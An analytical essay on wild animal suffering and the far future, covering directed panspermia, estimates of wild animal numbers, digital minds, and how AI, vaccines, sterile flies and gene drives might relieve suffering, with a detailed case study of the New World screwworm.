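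The draft also considers whether life could be worth creating for something other than welfare, such as the value of ecosystems or the "meaning" of an animal's life. It objects that it is presumptuous to decide for animals that they should exist for the sake of something that makes no difference to how their lives feel. This is a strong objection to the claim that existing would be in the animals' interest, but Mautner and other biocentrists don't need that claim, because they value life for itself. The draft argues only from the animals' interests and does not weigh them against possible benefits to humanity, though it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks those benefits are large enough.

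### Soryl and Sandberg's case for waiting

In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) conclude, more narrowly, that nobody should attempt directed panspermia yet. They think it may soon be possible, partly because the equipment could be simple. According to Centauri Dreams, they consider a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried bacterial spores sufficient. Sheaths would protect the spores from ultraviolet light and dissolve in water, and the container could open by expanding as it warmed, without electronics.

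They also suggest that genetic modification could make evolution on the planet about 1,000 times faster. At that rate, animals would take three million years to evolve, instead of the three billion they took on Earth. This idea is much more speculative than the container, since the modified genes would keep evolving. Sandberg expects a basic mission to become affordable very soon, even for small countries and wealthy individuals.

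Soryl and Sandberg compare how biocentrism and welfarism would judge a mission to seed a planet with life. Sandberg describes the two as extremes, with most other moral views somewhere between them. A biocentrist would favour seeding because it makes life more abundant and protects it against a disaster on Earth, and would consider the mission a success even if life on the planet never got beyond bacteria.

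For a welfarist, the mission would start to matter only when sentient beings evolved, and its value would then depend on whether they had good lives. Soryl and Sandberg stress that people can't take good lives for granted, whereas someone who wants to maximize life can assume that more life is better. If the animals' lives went badly, the result could be what Soryl and Sandberg call astronomical suffering. Intelligent beings might eventually evolve too, and Koberlein notes in *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that they could have wars and famines of their own.

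The paper treats the disagreement between moral views as one kind of uncertainty, alongside uncertainty about what would evolve and how it would feel, and does not try to prove that one view is correct. Because of this uncertainty, and because seeding might be irreversible and no global system coordinates decisions about it, the paper proposes a temporary moratorium until people can predict the long-term outcomes well enough to make an "ethically robust" decision. It also calls for discussion during that time, so that nobody seeds a planet without widespread agreement.

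A short moratorium is a reasonable compromise because a biocentrist can still have a living planet after waiting a century, whereas terraforming now may lead to billions of years of the suffering a welfarist wants to prevent. But the moratorium would end only once biologists could predict how animals would feel after hundreds of millions of years of evolution on another planet. They may never be able to do this, in which case the moratorium would become permanent and the biocentrist would never get a living planet.

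Waiting also has a drawback unrelated to events on Earth, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. According to Centauri Dreams, Soryl and Sandberg calculate that every year we lose the chance to reach three galaxies, along with about a billion potentially habitable planets. Sandberg therefore says we can't wait too long and are under "cosmic time pressure".

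A century of waiting would put 300 galaxies and 100 billion potentially habitable planets out of reach. If a billion galaxies are still reachable, that is less than one galaxy in three million. Research that made a good outcome even slightly more likely on the remaining planets would easily make up for the loss. The galaxies we are losing are the most distant ones, which only a craft travelling at close to the speed of light could reach. Gravity holds our own galaxy together, so the planets a slow container of spores might reach will stay within reach. Someone who expects a seeded planet to contain mostly suffering wouldn't regret losing any of these planets.

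### Keeping the option open

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. If people leave a planet lifeless, their descendants can still seed it, but they may be unable to undo a seeding that has already happened. According to the draft, senders would probably choose or design organisms to be as resilient as possible, which could make the new biosphere even harder to end than Earth's.

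O'Brien makes a related point using the longtermist idea of a persistent state, a situation likely to last for a very long time once it begins. Sentient animal life on Earth is an example, having survived several mass extinctions. His 2024 argument assumes that most wild animals have bad lives. The argument from duty doesn't need that assumption, and the argument from option value assumes even less, only a serious chance that seeding would turn out badly.

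Senders might try to make seeding less permanent by giving the microbes a genetic kill switch that destroys them on a signal. But any microbe in which the switch had stopped working would survive and multiply when the others died. So a switch that worked at first could easily be useless by the time animals evolved.

The main obstacle to ending a biosphere on Mars would be moral. People could shut down the factories that kept it warm, but this would freeze every frog on the planet. Anyone who accepts the draft's reply to the logger argument thinks that killing animals is harder to justify than refusing to create them. So people might have to keep the factories running even if they agreed that nobody should have brought frogs to Mars.

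Option value is a reason to leave lifeless planets lifeless, but it is also a reason not to destroy existing wildlife, including Earth's. Someone who suspects that wild animals have bad lives could be wrong, or people might later learn to improve those lives, and a destroyed ecosystem would be very hard to bring back.

How much option value matters depends on what people will learn and whether they will still be able to act on it. Suppose a seeded biosphere would be either good or bad by the same amount, and someone thinks it more likely to be good, with probability *p*. A century of research has a chance *r* of revealing the answer, and humanity has a chance *s* of still being able to seed planets afterwards. If a good biosphere is worth one unit, seeding now is worth 2*p* − 1. Waiting is worth

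*s*[*rp* + (1 − *r*)(2*p* − 1)].

If research reveals whether the biosphere would be good, people seed only if it would be. If it doesn't, they go ahead on their original estimate. Waiting is better for anyone whose *p* is below the figure in the table.

| Chance that humanity can still act in a century | Research is certain to reveal the answer | Research has a one-in-two chance | Research has a one-in-ten chance |
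|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 92% |
| 5 in 6 | 86% | 78% | 60% |
| 1 in 2 | 67% | 60% | 52% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 51% | 50% |

Someone who is 75% sure that seeding would turn out well should wait if humanity has a five-in-six chance of still being able to seed later and research has a one-in-two chance of revealing whether it would turn out well. If humanity's chance were only one in two, the same person should launch now, even if research were certain to succeed. The argument for waiting therefore fails when humanity is too likely to lose the ability to seed soon, whether through extinction or through a collapse that leaves survivors unable to build spacecraft.

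Waiting can also fail if only some groups wait. Suppose 100 groups could launch a probe carrying microbes, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so in the next decade. The chance that at least one launches is about 63%. Any planet that received the microbes would no longer be lifeless, even if every other group had held back.

Humanity could prepare probes now and launch them only if a catastrophe seemed close. This would keep the option open for longer, but some disasters give no warning. A stock of finished probes would also make it easier for one group to launch without the agreement of others.

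Also, only people who already think that seeding is likely to be good would see a coming catastrophe as a reason to launch. A biocentrist might see the probes as life's last chance, but someone who expects mostly suffering would see no benefit in launching them. Nor would a catastrophe remove the duty in O'Brien's argument. A couple who knew they were about to die would not usually think this a good reason to conceive a child whom nobody would look after.

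## How many animals could be involved?

O'Brien's argument from duty would apply even to someone who stocked a single pond on Mars. But most people who worry about spreading wildlife are concerned with how many animals it could involve, and Earth is the only planet where anyone can count animals.

### Animals on Earth today

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the combined weight of every major group of living things, and its appendix gives the number of individuals, rounded to the nearest power of ten. Tomasik's *How Many Wild Animals Are There*, on the Reducing Suffering website, reprints those counts next to his own rougher ones. The table below combines them with other estimates. Arthropods are animals with jointed legs and a hard outer skeleton, such as insects, mites and shrimps. Nematodes are roundworms, most too small to see.

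| Group | Rough number alive at one time | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals | 10<sup>11</sup> | 25 billion to 1 trillion |
| Wild birds | 10<sup>11</sup> | 50 billion to 428 billion |
| Reptiles | Very uncertain | 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Amphibians | Very uncertain | 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Fish | 10<sup>15</sup> | 3.5 trillion to 10<sup>15</sup> or more |
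| Land arthropods | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Marine arthropods | 10<sup>20</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> or more |
| Nematodes | 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> |

Even the figures for mammals are uncertain. Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* gives almost 56 billion bats and 25 billion rodents. According to the Weizmann Institute, bats make up two-thirds of all wild mammals, which implies a total of about 84 billion. Tomasik's page mentions a critic who estimates only 25 billion, after adjusting for ecologists' tendency to study places where animals are plentiful.

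*Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* (Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell, 2021) combines expert counts of 724 species with birdwatchers' records of the rest. Its median estimate is about 50 billion birds, but its mean is about 428 billion because a few very high possible totals raise it. Calculations of the expected number of birds should use the mean, which is more than eight times the median.

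Estimates for fish differ much more. Live Science gives 3.5 trillion, and the figure from Bar-On and colleagues is nearly 300 times higher. Much of the uncertainty concerns small fish that live hundreds of metres down. Bristlemouths alone may number 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>. Recent estimates of the total weight of these mid-depth fish run from 2 billion to 19.5 billion tonnes, according to *Target Strength and swimbladder morphology of Mueller's pearlside (Maurolicus muelleri)*. Sonar surveys give totals more than ten times higher than older net surveys did, partly because the fish avoid nets.

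The familiar figure of 10<sup>18</sup> insects worldwide probably goes back to 1960, when the entomologist C. B. Williams extrapolated from soil samples taken at one research station in England. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) uses about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites to estimate that there are 10<sup>19</sup> arthropods in the soil, give or take a factor of two. More than 95% of these are mites and springtails, which are not insects. That leaves fewer than 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> other soil arthropods, including about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> ants. Arthropods above ground add little to the count. The researchers warn that their samples come mostly from rich countries and from seasons when arthropods are abundant.

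Which animals dominate depends on how they are counted. Nematodes outnumber fish by a million to one, but fish outweigh nematodes by 35 to one. Tomasik prefers a compromise that multiplies the number of animals by the square root of their brain size. If body weight stands in for brain size, marine arthropods have the largest total, about twice that of nematodes and nearly 400 times that of fish. Someone who doubts that shrimps and worms feel anything would ignore both groups and start with fish.

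Many head counts also leave out the young. *Counting animals* (abrahamrowe and mal_graham, 2026) starts with 50.5 billion adult birds and estimates that about 165 billion birds die each year, counting from hatching. A calculation from the adults alone gives 20 billion. The gap varies greatly between species. In the paper's rough models, a stable population of 500 million adult ants has about 2 billion deaths a year, while the same number of adult aphids has about 400 billion. Including young birds only about doubles the number of days lived, so the correction matters most to people who think dying is the worst part of a wild animal's life.

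Treating all of Earth's wildlife as one unit makes it easier to compare possible futures. If there are really ten times as many fish as the table shows, a copy of Earth would also have ten times as many, so a thousand Earths would still have a thousand times as many fish as one. A biosphere-year is one such unit lasting for one year, and Earth has had roughly 500 million of them since animals became common. A terraformed Mars would be less than a full unit, because its surface is only about as large as Earth's land area, and most of Earth's fish and arthropods live in the sea.

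### Šimčikas's comparison

Saulius Šimčikas, a researcher on animal welfare, has compared several ways in which wildlife could matter in the far future.

| Scenario | Possible scale | What might keep the number of animals down |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife stays on Earth | One planet | People may replace nature with something else |
| Terraforming | Roughly 300 million habitable planets in the galaxy | Machines may settle space instead of people |
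| Space habitats | Over 100 times Earth's land area from the dwarf planet Ceres alone | Settlers may not want free-living animals |
| Seeding without settlement | 100 billion to 400 billion planets in the galaxy, plus moons | Animals have to evolve, and nobody must use the planet first |
| Simulated wildlife | Depends on computing power | Detailed simulations are expensive |

Šimčikas put some of these scenarios into a model that multiplies rough guesses. Terraforming ranked as by far the most important, with deliberate seeding second. He calls the model very speculative but thinks the top two rankings are quite robust.

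Either would probably involve more animals than wildlife on Earth, which is limited to one planet. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that settlers will terraform 1% of the 300 million habitable planets, or 3 million planets. The expected number of terraformed planets is then 3,000, and it would fall below one only if the chance were less than one in 3 million. This comparison assumes that each planet gets as much wildlife as Earth and keeps it for as long, but terraforming would still involve more animals even if either assumption were far off.

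Seeding could reach many more planets than terraforming, since microbes don't need a planet people can live on. Šimčikas expects an advanced civilization to take most planets apart or use them for something it values more. It might still seed planets too remote to be useful, even if it cared only a little about wildlife. The model does not fully account for how soon people could send microbes.

The model leaves out space habitats because Šimčikas did not know how to estimate their importance, but he tentatively considers them more important than terraforming. He thinks people are more likely to build them, since they could start small, design each habitat as they liked and perhaps earn more from it. Habitats could also provide far more room, because settlers on a planet would live only on its surface, leaving most of its material unused. Breaking up Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid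 belt, would supply enough material for more than 40 million of O'Neill's large cylinders.

Šimčikas says that a terraformed planet may need wildlife in a way that a habitat doesn't, and that it would have large areas people never use, such as deep oceans. These points weaken his ranking considerably, because floor space is a poor guide to the number of animals. Settlers would create about as much land wildlife as Earth has now if they turned 1% of the land made from Ceres into woods and meadows as full of life as Earth's, but almost none if they grew all their plants in water and kept only a few cats.

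The number of animals would depend largely on the soil. A park covering 1% of a single cylinder would contain about 240 billion mites, springtails and other small arthropods if its soil held them at Earth's average density. Even managers who had carefully kept out flies and frogs might not think of these animals as wildlife.

### The conditions a seeding mission must meet

A mission that sends microbes to another star adds suffering only if it meets several conditions. Šimčikas lists the main ones. The chances below are illustrative, and each applies only if the mission has met the conditions above it.

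| Condition | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The microbes reach the planet | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| The planet is lifeless and would have stayed that way | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |
| The microbes survive and spread | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 |
| Their descendants evolve into sentient animals | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 |
| No civilization takes over the planet first | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 |

None of these chances is very small, but together they leave a one in a thousand chance that a mission meets every condition. Šimčikas adds that something else, such as a natural disaster, could wipe out the new life. The expected amount of wildlife is still large because a biosphere can last so long. If animals would survive for 500 million years on a planet that met every condition, each mission, which could be one small container of spores, would add 500,000 biosphere-years in expectation. That is as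 much wildlife as Earth will have over the next half a million years.

The chance that sentient animals evolve is the hardest to estimate. If it were one in a million instead of one in ten, the overall chance would fall to one in 100 million, and each mission would add only five biosphere-years. Five years of all the wildlife on Earth would still involve a great deal of suffering if wild animals have bad lives, or a great deal of happiness if they have good ones.

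The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a mission makes little difference if life would have arisen on the planet anyway or if somebody else would have seeded it later. Šimčikas notes that the easier seeding is, the more likely that aliens have already seeded the best planets or that future humans will. A method that makes the first condition easy to meet therefore makes the second somewhat harder.

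The last condition depends on what happens to humanity. If people or their machines spread through the galaxy, they will probably reach the planet long before animals evolve there, and could then stop or change the process. The planet is most likely to be left alone if humanity launches the microbes and then dies out or never learns to travel between stars. An expanding civilization could also create far more wildlife by other means.

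Sending more probes raises the expected number of living planets, but the most likely result may still be none. A thousand missions with the chances in the table would produce one planet with animals on average. But the last three conditions could turn out the same way everywhere, because every probe carries the same microbes and the same civilization could take over all the planets. In that case, the average would still be one, but the missions would have a 99.6% chance of producing no planets with animals and a 0.4% chance of producing about 250.

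The table also omits the possibility that an intelligent species evolves and spreads through the galaxy. Šimčikas thinks this could matter more than everything else about a seeding mission, even if it is very unlikely. The species might create wildlife on millions of planets or remove suffering from all of them, and the senders could not predict which.

He is much less worried about microbes that spacecraft carry by accident, at least in our own solar system. Mars may become somewhat more habitable in 1 billion to 1.5 billion years, but most of it would probably still be as harsh as Antarctica's dry valleys, so complex animals are unlikely to evolve there without human help.

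### Simulated wildlife

Simulated animals would not need a planet, and a programmer could copy a simulated forest as easily as a file. Tomasik points out that simulated animals could also appear in programs that aren't about nature. For example, a virtual living room might contain a fly caught in a spider's web because a real living room would.

But a game needs only a fly that looks realistic from a distance, and a short piece of code can move its wings without simulating the detailed brain the fly would need to suffer. Šimčikas expects designers to look hard for such shortcuts because detailed simulations use so much computing power. He also doubts that scientists would spend a large share of a civilization's resources on rerunning evolution or history. He therefore guesses that simulated wildlife would use a small share of all computing, though he says he can talk himself into ranking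 it first or last among the scenarios.

There are some reasons to take simulated animal suffering more seriously. A faithful copy of a mouse's brain may be more likely to feel something than most other programs, because mice probably do. Mice also have smaller brains than people, so the same amount of computing could simulate many more of them. Realism might also require more animals than the designers want. Tomasik has suggested that an accurate simulation of one person's surroundings might have to include the wildlife around them, and perhaps the past that produced it, because everything in the world affects everything else. This argument seems weak for most uses of simulation, since users would rarely notice missing worms.

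### Would digital minds outnumber wild animals?

Simulated animals are one kind of digital mind, or mind that runs on a computer. Like Tomasik, Šimčikas expects that most minds will eventually be digital, and few of them would have to resemble animals. If they are right, even millions of terraformed planets could hold only a small part of all the happiness and suffering there will ever be.

Nearly all wildlife depends on the sunlight that falls on a planet, and Earth receives only about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's output, but computers could run on solar panels anywhere in space. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, the Sun's whole output could power about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> minds of human size. That is about 60 times the number of fish on 300 million copies of Earth. If computers were a thousand times less efficient than that, the Sun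 could still power 20 times as many minds as there are nematodes on Earth.

Digital minds might also run faster than animal minds. Signals in nerves travel at up to 120 metres a second, while electronic signals can approach the speed of light. People could copy a finished mind in moments, whereas a frog has to grow from an egg. And computers can work in places where no animal could live.

These numbers are estimates of what is possible, and a civilization might not use its energy this way. It might run one enormous mind, or use most of its power for calculations that involve no feeling. The argument also assumes that a computer can be sentient. Some philosophers think that a mind depends on how information flows through a system, so it could run on silicon as well as on cells. Others think that feeling requires something about living brains that a program can't copy. If they are right, thinking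 machines would not suffer even if they filled a solar system, and their numbers would not make animals matter any less.

Even someone who is fairly sure that machines can't feel could expect there to be more sentient digital minds than wild animals. Suppose that a star has one living planet with 10<sup>21</sup> animals, and could power 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> digital minds instead. The minds outnumber the animals by 20,000 to one. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that such minds would exist and be sentient would still expect 200 times as many of them as animals. The expected number of animals would be larger only if the chance was below one in 20,000. Šimčikas accepts this sort of reasoning, and concludes that spreading wildlife is among the most important issues for the far future only for people who are very confident that digital minds can't or won't be sentient.

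He therefore does not think that preventing the spread of wildlife should be a top priority for people who want to improve the far future. This is a claim about where to put limited effort, and it does not make any individual animal's suffering less severe. The two problems may also arise in different futures. If people insisted on living outdoors in real nature, they might terraform many planets and build few digital minds, and wildlife could then be the larger problem.

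### Should tiny probabilities guide action?

Much of the case for worrying about distant wildlife, and most of the case for worrying about digital minds instead, comes from multiplying a probability by a very large number. This method works well for familiar risks. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and an insurer with a million customers can check its estimates. Nobody can check such an estimate for whether animals will evolve on a seeded planet, so a person who guesses one in ten has little basis for persuading someone who guesses one in a million.

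Taken to an extreme, the method leads to absurd conclusions. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to help a vast number of people in return. However unlikely you think this is, the stranger can promise to help so many people that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people would keep the wallet, and they would be right to suspect a method that implies they should hand it over.

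Šimčikas mentions a real proposal that raises the same problem. Some physicists think it may be possible to create new universes in a laboratory, and these could contain an enormous or even infinite number of wild animals. Any chance of infinite suffering, even one below one in a trillion, makes the expected suffering infinite, so preventing such universes would matter more than every other project. But the universes might also contain infinite happiness, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Šimčikas does not try to rank this scenario against the others.

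One response is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a million. This would justify refusing the mugger, but it causes a problem when many people act separately. Suppose 1,000 groups each plan to launch a probe, and each probe has a one-in-10-million chance of producing a planet full of suffering. Every group could ignore its own risk, but together they would create a risk of about one in 10,000, well above the threshold.

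It is better to trust the multiplication only as far as there is some evidence for each number. The one-in-1,000 chance in the table is a guess, but biologists know something about how well microbes survive in space, and evolution has produced animals at least once. Engineers routinely guard against many risks that are no larger. Nobody has comparable evidence about laboratory universes. Digital minds fall somewhere in between, since computers exist and are improving quickly, but there is no agreed test for whether a computer can feel.

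Large numbers also don't determine whether spreading animals would be good or bad. Someone who expects mostly happy animals could use the same numbers to argue for launching as many probes as possible. If a person thinks the good and bad outcomes are equally likely and equally large, they cancel out however many planets are involved. But with numbers this large, even a 51 to 49 lean based on a hunch about whether tadpoles have good lives can seem to justify almost any effort.

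How much a small chance of harm should count also depends on what people would have to give up to avoid it. A space agency would give up very little by not launching a kilogram of spores, so a poorly supported one-in-1,000 chance of harm may be reason enough to hold back. Someone considering a career preventing such launches has reason to demand better evidence, because they could use those years to help animals alive now.

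## Could advanced AI relieve suffering in the wild?

People who want to help animals living today have proven ways to help a hen or a stray dog, but very few ways to help a wild frog. Advanced AI might find more, and what it learned about ponds on Earth would also be useful to anyone stocking a pond on another world.

To improve life in a single pond, an AI system would need information about how the animals there feel and a way to compare their experiences. Suppose a treatment frees 1,000 frogs from a painful parasite, and the healthier frogs eat 100,000 more flies a year. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the flies' deaths matter compared with the frogs' relief. Better data about frogs can't settle that question, which is partly moral.

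The system would also have to predict how a change spreads. In the 1950s the disease myxomatosis killed nearly all of Britain's rabbits. The grass they had grazed grew taller and shaded the soil, and a species of red ant that needs warm ground declined. Caterpillars of the large blue butterfly live in that ant's nests, and by 1979 the butterfly had died out in Britain. Each step is easy to follow in hindsight but hard to predict, because a community of 1,000 species has almost 500,000 pairs that might affect each other. AI could check far more of these pairs than a biologist can, if somebody has recorded which species live there and what each one eats.

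Treating wild animals individually would also be expensive. Earth has roughly 100 billion wild mammals, so a treatment that cost one dollar per animal would cost $100 billion each time. Treating 10<sup>19</sup> soil arthropods at a millionth of a dollar each would cost $10 trillion. For most small animals, relief would have to come from something that spreads by itself or from a change to their habitat.

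### Models may improve faster than data

Wild Animal Initiative considered these problems in a 2025 analysis of transformative AI, which it defined as AI that surpasses highly trained humans at intellectual work. It expects theory and modelling to speed up well before fieldwork. An AI system can write a better population model by itself, but it needs a person or a very capable robot to catch a wild vole for a blood sample.

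Missing data could then become the main obstacle. A model might predict exactly how many voles will live in a meadow if the farmer mows it later in the year. But without reliable welfare markers, researchers couldn't use it to tell whether the voles would be better off. AI could suggest markers, but someone would have to test them on living voles.

The analysis therefore suggests that researchers who expect transformative AI within about 20 years should do more physiological work now and leave some of the modelling to future AI. This seems sensible, although the advice suits an organization that already funds such work. Luke Hecht, a scientist at the Initiative, warned that officials might accept an AI system's best guess about wild animals and stop paying for the fieldwork that could prove it wrong.

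Monitoring may improve sooner than other fieldwork. AI can already pick out a behaviour in long video recordings once researchers have trained it on examples, and the Initiative imagines audio recorders sensitive enough to detect one animal's heartbeat. Actual uses are still modest. *Screwworm neutralizer* (Camp, 2026) describes $105 million in US funding for 40 projects against a parasitic fly, including AI-assisted surveillance. The projects mainly aim to protect cattle, but finding infested animals quickly also gives some information about their welfare. Predicting the results of an intervention is harder. In the online discussion of the Initiative's analysis, one researcher had found no clear case of AI doing this for wildlife management.

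### Vaccines and contraceptives

Since 1978, European governments have scattered baits containing rabies vaccine for foxes to eat, eliminating fox rabies from most of western Europe. Baits can vaccinate wild animals without anyone catching them. AI could help design vaccines for other diseases and work out where to drop the baits, though each vaccine would still need testing in its target species.

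Fox numbers rose in several countries after rabies declined, which points to a general problem with preventing deaths. In a stable population, deaths equal births, so if the does in a forest have 1,000 fawns a year, 1,000 deer die each year. A vaccine that saves 200 of them lets the herd grow for a while, but once food runs short, at least 200 more will die each year of other causes, such as hunger or cold. The deer still benefit if the disease was a worse way to die or if they have more good months first, but the vaccine has done harm if starvation is worse than the disease.

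Fertility control avoids this problem because it reduces births. On Assateague Island, off the east coast of the United States, rangers began darting wild mares with a contraceptive vaccine in the 1990s. The treated mares lived longer and were in better condition, partly because pregnancy and nursing no longer wore them down.

Contraceptive darts are practical for a small herd of horses, but not for the frogs in a lake. A contraceptive in the water might reach the frogs, along with everything else that lives there. Natural selection would also favor frogs that responded weakly to the drug, because they would leave more young than the others, and after enough generations most frogs might be resistant.

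### The screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat living flesh. The female lays her eggs in the navel of a newborn animal or in a wound, which may be as small as a tick bite. The maggots burrow inwards as they feed, and the growing wound attracts more flies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026), a severe infestation can kill within one to two weeks, and where the flies are abundant, up to 100% of newborn animals may have infested navels.

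Screwworms sometimes infest people, so there is unusually direct evidence of how painful infestation is. Freethink's *CRISPR could eradicate horrific parasite that's killing cattle* quotes the biologist Kevin Esvelt as saying that doctors immediately give patients morphine so that surgeons can cut the maggots out. Wild animals endure infestation without morphine, and *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm* (Potter, 2026) cites estimates that screwworms killed 60% to 80% of the white-tailed deer in Texas in the 1930s and 1940s.

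From the 1950s, the US Department of Agriculture fought the fly by breeding it in factories, sterilizing it with radiation and releasing it from aircraft. A female usually mates only once, so if her mate is sterile she has no young. The table shows this for an imaginary population that starts with a million wild males and a million wild females. Each female that finds a fertile mate leaves five daughters and five sons, and the factory releases a fixed number of sterile males each generation.

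| Generation | Wild females, with 9 million sterile males | Wild females, with 3 million sterile males |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 1,840,000 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 3,490,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 9,390,000 |
| 5 | 0 | Still growing |

With 9 million sterile males, nine in ten matings fail at first, and that share rises as wild males become scarcer. With 3 million, enough matings succeed that the wild population grows despite the releases.

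The department released enough sterile flies to eradicate screwworms from the United States, declaring every state except Texas free of them in 1966, and Texas in 1982. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear methods for screwworm eradication* dates eradication to 1991 in Mexico and 2006 in Panama. After that, weekly releases over the Darién Gap, the wilderness where Panama meets Colombia, kept South American flies from moving north.

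In 2023 this barrier failed. No government has publicly explained why, but the Congressional Research Service mentions growing cattle numbers in the area, factory-bred males that may have become worse at competing for mates, and too few sterile flies to restore the barrier once the parasite had crossed it. Mexico and Central America have since reported about 185,000 animal cases. The first US case of the outbreak was a calf in Texas on June 3, 2026. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) reports 116 US cases by November 6, nearly 55% more than on October 29. Cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona kept rising through the month, according to *More New World screwworm cases are detected* (Scott, 2026). These counts probably miss most infested wild animals, since hardly anyone inspects deer the way ranchers inspect cattle.

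The response now resembles the right-hand column of the table. *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reports that a shortage of sterile flies is hampering the response. North America's only fully operational sterile-fly factory, in Panama, makes about 100 million a week. A plant under construction in Texas could make up to 300 million.

Releasing only male flies would also help. Factories now release sterile flies of both sexes, but the females contribute nothing and compete with wild females for mates. Researchers at NC State developed strains in which females die unless their food contains the antibiotic tetracycline, so a factory can breed both sexes and then release only males. Breakthrough Journal's *Bioengineering the Ultimate Honeypot* reports that in June US regulators gave emergency authorization to NovoFly, a male-only strain from the university and the Department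 of Agriculture. *US tests GMO flies in rush to fight flesh-eating livestock pest* (Polansek and Schlitz, 2026) reports that in July scientists in Panama were preparing to test modified flies in outdoor cages.

### How a gene drive spreads

In Upworthy Science's *When Are We Obligated To Edit Wild Creatures?*, Esvelt argues that sterile flies aren't powerful enough to eradicate the screwworm from South America, because the screwworm is more entrenched there and the terrain is rougher. He thinks a gene drive could do it.

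A parent passes an ordinary gene to each of its offspring with a probability of one half. A gene drive raises this to nearly one. The usual design relies on CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place:

1. A fly inherits the drive from one parent and the normal version of the gene from the other.
2. In the cells that will make its eggs or sperm, the drive produces an enzyme that cuts the normal version.
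3. The cell repairs the cut by copying the matching chromosome, which contains the drive.
4. Nearly all of the fly's eggs or sperm now carry the drive.

Let *q* be the share of the population's copies of the gene that contain the drive. If flies mate at random, the copying always works and the drive does its carriers no harm, the share in the next generation is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup>.

An ordinary gene that made no difference to survival would stay at about *q*. A drive that starts at 1% reaches 15% after four generations, 47% after six and 99% after nine. A screwworm generation takes about three weeks in warm weather, so nine generations would take about six months in one well-mixed population. Spreading across a continent would take longer because the flies would have to travel. Elephant generations last about 25 years, so nine of them would take more than two centuries.

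Designers can make a population collapse by putting the drive inside a gene that females need to breed. Females with one copy of the drive are fertile, but those with two are sterile. Males breed and pass it on either way. When the drive is rare, hardly any female has two copies, so it spreads. Once it is common, most females have two and can't breed, so the population collapses. Colossal Biosciences, a US company, proposed such a drive against the screwworm in 2026. It would spread more slowly than it would under the formula, because sterile females don't pass it on.

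A gene drive might also fail. Sometimes a cell repairs the cut made by the drive's enzyme without copying the drive, which can leave a working gene that the enzyme no longer recognizes. Flies with that gene can breed while those around them are sterile, so their descendants may take over. Designers can reduce this risk by cutting the gene in several places at once. Esvelt says that a gene drive alone can't cause extinction, but that one combined with conventional methods might remove a species from the wild.

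Work on a gene drive against screwworms is at an early stage. In Uruguay, the veterinarian Alejo Menchaca and his colleagues were about to begin caged laboratory trials, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Scientists in Uruguay investigate deployment of gene drives to eradicate screwworms* (2024). Through its GUARDIAN programme, the Pentagon's research agency has called for proposals for gene drives against screwworms and for models of how the drives would affect populations, according to the contracts website HigherGov (2026). DefenseScoop's *DARPA aiding America’s fight against flesh-eating screwworm invasion* (2026) reports that the screwworm work began in late April.

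AI could probably shorten the design stage by finding stretches of DNA that can't change without breaking the gene and by simulating millions of releases. Caged flies would still need weeks to produce each generation. A self-spreading gene drive would also cross borders, so one country's release could change the flies in its neighbours' fields, and the neighbours would presumably expect a say in the decision.

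### Pearce's proposal

Without screwworms, wild animals would still starve, freeze and get eaten. The philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s for going much further by re-engineering animals' capacity for pain. One gene he discusses, SCN9A, helps nerves transmit pain signals. A few people have no working copy and feel no pain, while other variants make pain milder or stronger. Pearce suggests gene drives could spread the pain-reducing variants through wild populations.

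People who feel no pain often injure themselves badly without noticing, and a wild animal that felt no pain would probably die young. Pearce's long-term answer is to replace pain with degrees of pleasure. A healthy frog would feel wonderful, while a frog with an injured leg would feel only fairly good and would protect the leg to get the better feeling back. Ng's model of evolution implies that this could work, but also that using pleasure alone takes more resources. If that is right, a frog that regained pain through a mutation would have an advantage, and somebody would have to remove such mutations indefinitely.

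It would also be hard to tell whether the change had worked. A paralysing drug stops a patient from flinching but doesn't stop the pain, and an edited gene might likewise stop a fish from reacting to pain it still feels. Pearce's proposal therefore needs advanced AI more than the other tools do, since somebody would have to work out how feeling arises in thousands of species. It also needs validated measures of welfare, which AI can't produce through computation alone.

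### Could the help do more harm?

Esvelt writes that eliminating screwworms from North America had "no obvious ecological effects". That is encouraging, but it is hard to reconcile with estimates that the parasite killed most of the deer in Texas. If it did, removing it must have affected the plants that deer eat and the smaller animals that live among those plants. Deer numbers in Texas did rise greatly afterwards. Either the estimates are too high or there were large effects that few people looked for.

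More deer also means that more can go hungry in a drought. But few deaths can be much worse than being eaten alive for a week or two, so a deer that starves instead has probably suffered less, especially if it lived for some years first. Combining eradication with fertility control would make the benefit more certain. The flies may matter too, if they can feel. A factory that breeds 100 million flies a week produces more than 5 billion a year, while a gene drive might need only a few releases.

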